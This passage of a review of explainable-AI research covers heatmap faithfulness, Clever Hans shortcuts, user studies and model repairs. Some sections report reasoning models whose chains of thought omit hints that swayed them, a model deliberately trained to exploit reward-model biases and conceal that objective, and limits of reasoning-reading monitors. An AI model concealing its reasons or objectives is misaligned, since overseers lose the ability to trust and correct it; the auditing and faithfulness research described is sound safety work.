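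The −2 is faithful, because setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 3 to 5. But a reader might conclude that heavy lorries carry less cargo, which is false. On its own, $x_2$ is unrelated to the cargo, and the model uses it only to cancel the noise in $x_1$. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. The tests above would not catch the mistake. ROAR would even confirm that $x_2$ is important, because a model retrained without it would have to estimate the cargo from the loaded weight alone. A readable model doesn't help either, since the formula $x_1 - x_2$ is already easy to read. This is a serious problem for Samek and colleagues' hope that scientists will learn laws of nature from explanations. If a climate scientist finds a region with a strong negative score, the network may only be using that region to cancel noise.

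### Do language models give their real reasons?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This may be the most readable kind of explanation, but it is another output of the network, and training doesn't necessarily make it an accurate record of how the network reached the answer.

Researchers test it much as they test heatmaps, by changing the input. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the reasoning ought to mention it. The faithfulness rate is

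$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two of the first models with long visible reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. Across 10,276 switches, the average rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful.

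These numbers depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young first had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a pipeline that searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
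| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, presumably because the word search counts any reasoning that mentions the professor, even if the reasoning then presents the answer as independently reached. In a companion paper on these classifiers, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single number can capture.

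The choice of judge may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in Young's test, although Young's hints were more explicit. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study from Redwood Research, couldn't reproduce the 2025 figure with a recent judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but came close with Claude 3 Opus, a judge from the time of the original study.

The Redwood study covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. Every model followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints particularly often and rarely mentioned them. However, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning for many of the newest models, and the summary may have left the hint out. All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often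 than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap could arise because a model sometimes solves the problem properly on a second attempt. The gap shrank to 19 points when the researchers dropped the questions on which this happened.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

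Hints in a quiz are also easy to notice. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They asked 15 models with public weights for help on matters such as a county vote about resettling refugees. The models received either a summary of the user's views or e-mails or browsing history from which they had to infer them. This evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool, as when a software agent searches a mailbox. The researchers then measured how often, when an answer matched the user's views, the model's reasoning acknowledged that the answer was tailored to them.

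All 15 models admitted it less often when they had to infer the views, and also when the evidence came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put the hint in the user's message probably overstate how much agents disclose.

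### Is an omission a lie?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a large network. They gave hints to three small models. When the models switched answers, the usual test marked the reasoning as unfaithful in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In some settings this changed up to 60% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to them even though it didn't mention the hint.

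They also sampled many answers to each question and measured the chance that at least one of $k$ reasoning texts would mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this to mean that single texts are merely incomplete. But this measure rises with $k$ whenever a model sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in 10% of its attempts has about an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 ($1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$), but a user who reads only one text still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of it. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

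The objection is right that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning worthless. But this matters less to someone who reads the reasoning to check whether anything improper influenced the answer, because for that purpose an omission is as harmful as a false statement.

Another difficulty is that a language model can give different answers and explanations each time it is asked the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues, partly for this reason, that existing faithfulness tests don't suit such explanations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, deal with the variation by sampling 30 responses to each prompt. They judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what happens when somebody edits the prompt.

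In one case, the researchers asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". The model misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. The names may have misled it, since the code didn't use the parameters as a maximum and a minimum. If so, renaming them should reduce the errors. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 responses.

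Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to evaluate three tools that describe a language model's internal activity in words. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. In earlier experiments, the same kinds of tools had helped investigators find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Success on planted faults may therefore not carry over to faults that arise by themselves.

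### What each explanation can be used for

Heatmaps from LRP with $\alpha = 1$ or guided backpropagation can suggest which parts of an image a network uses as evidence, and the perturbation tests support that use. They shouldn't be the basis for claims about why the network output one label rather than another. For a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, a counterfactual is more useful than scores from integrated gradients or SHAP. An auditor who already suspects a shortcut may not need an explanation method, because covering the suspicious mark on a few hundred x-rays and running the network again would test the suspicion more directly.

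If a language model's reasoning includes an improper reason, a reviewer can remove that reason from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. But the reviewer learns little from finding no improper reason, especially when the model is an agent that reads other people's files.

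## Finding and correcting faults with explanations

Covering a suspicious mark works only for shortcuts that somebody already suspects. Samek and colleagues hoped that explanations would also reveal unsuspected ones. Repairing the model afterwards is a separate problem.

### The horse classifier

Researchers also call shortcuts Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The standard example in machine learning also involves horses. Lapuschkin first reported it in 2016, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) analysed it further. The paper compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics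 of small image patches.

Both classifiers were good at recognising horses. LRP heatmaps for the network marked the horse and its rider, but those for the older classifier were often brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags because people rarely look through ten thousand photographs one by one.

When the researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier's "horse" score fell greatly, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heatmap suggested where to look, and the edits established that the classifier relied on the tag. An ordinary accuracy test had missed this fault because the test photographs had the same tags.

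Whether such a strategy is a fault depends on what the model is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a computer version of pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. That much nudging would end the turn on a real table, but in the software it is a good way to score.

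### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person may never open the revealing one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image with a given label.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another and cluster them.
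4. Show a person the few groups that stand out.

Step 3 uses spectral clustering. If $W$ holds the similarities between heatmaps and $D$ is a diagonal table with each heatmap's total similarity to the others, the software computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of well-separated groups. For example, if four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

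SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's heatmaps for horse images. In one group, the heatmaps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, they marked the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one of the two models. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 labels by eye without noticing this. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed greatly.

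This is the best evidence in the horse study that explanations can reveal an unsuspected fault, although software was needed to sort the explanations. However, a shortcut may not form a group if it appears in a different place in every picture or affects the whole picture, as a colour cast does. A person also still has to decide which groups are faults. For example, a classifier that gives some weight to hurdles when identifying horses may do well on most photographs that people take of horses.

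### Hospital marks and models trained without labels

A more serious case involved chest x-rays. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on x-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Because of this difference, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

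Networks could identify the hospital from more than 99.9% of the images. Heatmaps showed that one clue was the metal token technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. The heatmaps helped to explain how a network could recognise a hospital, but the different pneumonia rates at the two sources and the test in Indiana had already revealed the risk that the network would use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

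Many developers now start from a large model that somebody else has trained on unlabelled images, or on images paired with captions, and add a small classifier for their own task. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined whether shortcuts in the large model carry over to the classifier. They built a COVID-19 detector from PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The positive examples came from a GitHub collection that also included some negatives, but most of the negatives came from the NIH.

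The detector reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%). The rate is uncertain because the sample is so small, but a detector with a rate near 40% would be useless in a clinic.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues looked at what made two x-rays similar according to PubMedCLIP. Such a model turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their numbers. A method called BiLRP explains this sum by combining ordinary LRP heatmaps:

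$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

BiLRP multiplies every pixel score from one image by every pixel score from the other (written $\otimes$), which gives a score for each pair of regions. For pairs of COVID-19 x-rays, the highest-scoring regions contained printed text. Comparing accuracy between the two collections also reveals a problem, but only if the developer knows which collection each image came from. BiLRP found the problem without that information or any diagnoses.

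The same analysis gave different results for general image models. In two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn by comparing cropped versions of the same image, relied on the trucks. In photographs of fish, all three relied on the people holding them. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method matters at least as much as the data. Training on captions rewards CLIP for reading text, and training on crops rewards the other two for recognising whatever is in the middle of the image.

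The researchers found another kind of shortcut in software that inspects factory products. A simple detector flagged a product as defective if its photograph differed too much from photographs of good ones. Heatmaps marked the defects but also some of the background, and further analysis traced the background's contribution to the score to fine, grainy detail. When the researchers switched to a better program for shrinking the photographs, which smooths out this detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

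*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it studied relied on shortcuts in at least some cases, each in its own way. Combining the detectors reduced the problem, and this can be done without knowing what the individual shortcuts are.

### Can people spot the fault?

In all these cases, specialists in explanation methods found the fault. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether other people could too. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 images in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier therefore learned to predict "wolf" whenever an image contained snow or a light background.

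Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
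| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible basis | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. The snow was easy to see, and the students knew about shortcuts and were asked to think about how the classifier worked. Nearly half had already guessed the answer from the two mistakes alone. The study also had no group that saw the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

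Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a stricter test. They inserted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) into photographs of dogs and x-rays of hands and knees, and each shortcut always accompanied one particular label. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images made it output that label more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

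When an image contained the tag, heatmaps for the faulty model usually marked it. But heatmaps for the sound model often marked it too, so they could raise a false alarm. Also, someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without one, and heatmaps for those images gave no recognisable sign of the fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions:

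- SmoothGrad, which averages sensitivity heatmaps over many noisy copies of the image.
- Concept scores from a method called TCAV. Somebody first collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and the software measures how often moving the model's internal activity towards that concept raises the score for a label.
- The training images that had most influenced the prediction.

The median ratings were:

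| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants without a warning never clearly rejected the faulty model. Even with a warning, only those who saw concept scores did so. But without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores still rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. A rating of 3 would probably not stop anybody from using the model, though it might prompt them to look further. The test also favoured concept scores, because a real investigator would have to think of the concept before the software could test for it.

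*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations, though not the ratings. It measures how much information explanations carry about whether a model relies on a shortcut, and finds that they often carry a lot, but in patterns that people can't see. This fits the padding case, where clustering revealed what people had missed by eye.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest x-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model, and others came from versions that the researchers had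 deliberately biased. One biased version indicated pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and another indicated heart failure for anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased versions highlighted irrelevant parts of the x-ray.

| What the clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% they got right alone |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
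| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but they did not protect clinicians from a biased model. The husky study asked people to investigate the model, whereas the clinicians in this experiment were trying to diagnose a patient, as they would in practice.

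### Confirmation bias

The confirmation bias that Tuia and colleagues warn about could explain some of these failures. If a doctor expects a model to diagnose pneumonia from the lungs, a heatmap that marks the lungs will reassure them. But the heatmap is evidence that the model is sound only if a faulty model would probably have produced a different one.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a shortcut. A sound model would produce a heatmap centred on the lungs 90% of the time, and a faulty one 70% of the time, because it uses the lungs as well. After seeing such a heatmap, the doctor should lower the probability of a fault to

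$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 0.16$$

A fall from 20% to 16% hardly justifies the time spent looking at the heatmap. Confirmation bias leads people to treat the heatmap as much stronger evidence than it is. They can correct for this by asking what the explanation would look like if the model were faulty, but that is difficult when nobody has a particular fault in mind.

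But there are other possible causes. Two thirds of the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that models could be biased in this way, so many may not have been looking for a fault. Others may not have known how to read a heatmap. Neither this experiment nor the one by Adebayo and colleagues can separate these causes, which need different remedies. Training could help people who don't know what a heatmap means, but it would do little about heatmaps that look the same for a sound and a faulty model.

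### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

A fault in a language model may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, so that an explanation cannot mark it at a single place in the input. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a fault in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to write answers that fit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

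Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed to find it. The successful teams combined several techniques, including searching the training data, provoking odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic.

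Bricken and colleagues later gave the job to software agents built on language models. A single agent found the cause in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the results of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a roundabout way of searching the data.

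Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran the exercise again with a tool that translates internal activity into text. It consists of two copies of the language model. The first, $V$, receives the list of numbers $h$ that represents the model's activity at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The second, $R$, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training minimises the error

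$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The trained tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in $h$. This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train $V$ to write summaries, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

In one investigation, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had concluded from weak clues that the user's first language was Russian. One clue might have been the word "vodka" in the user's message, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The hint about the user's language led them to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed that the explanations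 had pointed to a real fault that nobody had planted.

In the auditing exercise, agents with the new tool could find the hidden objective without the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. The new tool also helped agents that could search all the training data. But agents did better when given only the part of the data that contained the invented documents, where a search for "reward model" found them almost at once. There the new tool added nothing and may have distracted the agents. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen with its cause.

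This success is hard to generalise. The researchers started the tool from a copy of the faulty model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so the tool could draw on that knowledge. A version that read a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not their connection to reward models. The descriptions also contain made-up details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more often true, and the researchers rely on those.

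A method that succeeds on planted faults may also fail on natural ones, as experiments by Karvonen and colleagues suggested. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use a simpler approach. They compare a model's individual units before and after additional training, and find that this helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which a developer may have but an outside auditor usually won't.

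In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has prioritised such tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while work on translating internal activity into text is making progress. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. A monitor that has to catch misbehaviour as it happens has much less room for error than an investigator, who loses some time to a false description.

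### Penalising the wrong reasons

Once an expert has found a shortcut, a developer can retrain the model with a penalty for using it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had experts mark the irrelevant inputs of each training example, and minimised

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{p}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{p}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

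The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $\hat{p}_{nk}$ is the model's probability that example $n$ has label $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. The middle term is new and penalizes any sensitivity to inputs the expert has marked as irrelevant, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ of example $n$ is marked and 0 otherwise.

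Suppose a model predicts a disease with the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ indicates a lesion and $x_2$ a hospital tag. If every sick patient in the training data has both and every healthy patient has neither, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Keeping the weights small makes each 0.5, so a sick patient with a lesion but no tag scores only 0.5. A strong penalty on the tag's weight instead pushes $w_2$ towards 0 and $w_1$ towards 1, which fits the training data just as well and also works for patients without the tag.

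Real cases are usually harder. If the tag predicts the disease better than the lesion does, the penalty will reduce accuracy on any test set that contains the tag, and a developer who judges the repair by that test set would reject it.

The penalty can also miss a network's reliance on the tag, because it measures only the effect of small changes to the training images. The network's output could be flat near "tag present" and flat near "tag absent", with a jump in between. The derivative would then be zero for every training image, even though the tag still determined the answer.

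*Interpretations Are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared several penalties. In one task, the training images of handwritten digits had a grey patch in a corner whose shade revealed the digit, and the test images had patches of random shades. The penalty of Ross and colleagues raised test accuracy from about 60% to 99%. In another task, the digit's colour revealed which digit it was in training, and the test images reversed the colours. The same penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. An expert can mark the corner as a region to ignore, but can't mark a digit's colour separately because it occupies the same pixels as the shape. Rieger and colleagues designed a penalty on the influence of single pixels considered in isolation, which reached 31%.

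*Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons by Interacting with Their Explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to plant disease. The researchers trained a network to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves from images that record many wavelengths of light. Heatmaps showed that the network relied partly on the gel under the leaf samples. Plant scientists marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for relying on those areas. The heatmaps then concentrated on the leaf.

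A better heatmap is weak evidence that this training fixed the model, because the training optimised the heatmap directly. Images from the same laboratory can't show whether the fix worked either, since they include the same gel. The most convincing test would use leaves photographed on a different background.

### Removing a shortcut inside the model

Retraining a large model is expensive. A developer can instead remove the shortcut from the model's internal activity and leave the weights alone. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2022), Anders, Weber and colleagues collect images with and without the shortcut, find the direction $v$ in which the model's activity differs between them, and replace each activity $h$ with

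$$h' = h - v\,v^{T}(h - z)$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activity for images without the shortcut. Every image then looks, along this direction, like one without the shortcut.

This can also remove useful information. Suppose activity along $(1, 0)$ represents a tumour, and the direction found for the hospital tag is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which overlaps with it. With $z = (0, 0)$, the activity $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0.64, -0.48)$. The tumour signal falls by over a third, even though the image contained no tag.

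Kauffmann and colleagues made a cruder repair to CLIP. They removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and tested a truck classifier built on the model. Adding a logo to every image had reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. After the repair, accuracy was 85.0% with the logo and 85.2% without it. They restored the factory detector's performance by adding a blur that removed fine detail. Neither repair visibly reduced performance on the tested tasks, but other users of CLIP may need it to read text, for example to recognise road signs, and removing the channels could harm their results. Kauffmann and colleagues report no repair for the COVID-19 detector, where it would have mattered most, or for the models that focused on people instead of fish.

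It can also be hard to tell whether a repair has removed a fault or only hidden it. Shone and Dunlap studied language models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model could pass the developers' test and still contain it. A repair meant to remove a shortcut might also only hide it.

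### Did the explanation or the data do the work?

The simplest repair is to change the training data. If a collection has 100 photographs of horses, 20 of them with a source tag, and 900 photographs of other things without one, every tagged photograph shows a horse. After the tag is pasted onto 180 of the other photographs, only 20 of the 200 tagged photographs show a horse. That is 10%, the same as in the whole collection, so the tag no longer predicts whether a photograph shows a horse.

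Experts' marks can serve the same purpose. Schramowski and colleagues also describe a version of their method without a penalty. It replaces the marked region with other content, keeps the label and adds the new image to the training data. In both versions, the heatmap prompts the expert to mark the region, but the knowledge that the region is irrelevant comes from the expert.

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer of networks that had learned a shortcut, using a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. They used no explanation method. One network relied on the background to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the other relied on the person's gender to classify hair as blond or not blond. The table compares their results with those of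 the repairs described above. The "hard test" uses images on which the shortcut misleads the model or is no longer informative. For Kirichenko and colleagues, the hard-test figure is the accuracy for the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land.

| Task and shortcut | Repair | Ordinary test, before and after | Hard test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, logo | Remove text channels | 85.0% → 85.2% | 80.5% → 85.0% |
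| Factory defects, fine detail | Add a blur | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.93 |
| Digits, grey patch | Penalty | – | 60% → 99% |
| Birds, background | Retrain last layer on balanced data | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
| Hair colour, gender | Retrain last layer on balanced data | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% |

(The factory figures are F1 scores, which combine missed defects and false alarms; 1 is perfect.)

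Balanced data greatly improved results on the hard cases but lowered the ordinary test score by about four points. The tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a developer can correct a known shortcut without any explanation of the model. But somebody had to know that backgrounds and gender were the problem before balancing the images.

Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, object that developers often lack this knowledge, and that balancing becomes difficult when several shortcuts divide the data into tiny groups. Their software generates counterfactual images that change the model's answer, and a person judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the image goes into the training data with its original label. The same images serve as both the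 explanation and the new data, so it makes little sense to credit an improvement to one rather than the other.

For other methods, experiments could test whether the explanations themselves help people correct a model, but few are designed to do so. In another part of the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers without expertise in machine learning to improve a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The workers saw LIME's explanations and deleted words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on a separate collection of web pages than one that nobody had cleaned. A group that deleted words from a plain list might have done as well, since people can see without an explanation that "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with religion.

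A fair experiment would give two groups of developers the same faulty model, time and budget for new data, but give explanations to only one group. Neither group would know what the fault was. None of the repairs in the table comes from such an experiment.

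## What different users need from an explanation

Developers want explanations to help them repair a model. Most people who deal with a model's output can't repair it and have other questions. A nurse wants to know whether to go to a patient's bedside, and a customer refused a loan wants to know what would have got it approved. Huang and colleagues divide the audience in Earth science into four groups. Weather forecasters ask whether a forecast is accurate and why, policymakers ask whether they can trust the model, modellers ask how to improve it, and geoscientists ask what it can teach them about the Earth. Most fields have similar groups, as well as people affected by the decisions.

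| User | Typical questions | Explanations that might help | How the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did it fail here? What if this input were different? | Attributions, edited inputs | Run the model again |
| Domain expert, such as a doctor | Why this output and not the one I expected? Which other cases are like this one? | Attributions for both outputs, similar cases | Examine the patient |
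| Scientist | What has the model picked up that we don't know? | Attributions over many cases, concepts | Run an experiment or collect new data |
| Person affected | Why was I refused? What would have to change? | Main reasons, counterfactuals | Correct the data, apply again or appeal |

An explanation can match the question and still be useless to someone who misreads it or can't act on it.

### When clinicians want an explanation

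In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). The interviews were about a tool that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs are likely to set off a hospital alarm. Six of the 14 said that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when assigning a bed than when diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Rahman and colleagues expect junior staff to use explanations for learning, and senior staff to look at them mainly when the tool's output contradicts their judgment or adds something new.

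*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour at a Danish online clinic. Five of the nine psychologists who screen the clinic's patients tried a model that recommends one of four treatments based on questionnaires. Once they were used to the model, when they disagreed with a recommendation they stopped to compare its explanation with their own reading of the patient's record, rather than rejecting the model.

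One of the invented patients had low totals on every questionnaire, and the psychologists found the case hard to assess. The explanation showed that the model had relied mainly on a single answer reporting a phobia. One psychologist said, "Oh, didn't see that," and others had missed it too. Here the explanation made the output usable by pointing to a fact that the psychologists could check in seconds. But another psychologist noticed the phobia after seeing only the predicted probabilities, so a surprising prediction may sometimes be enough to make an expert look again.

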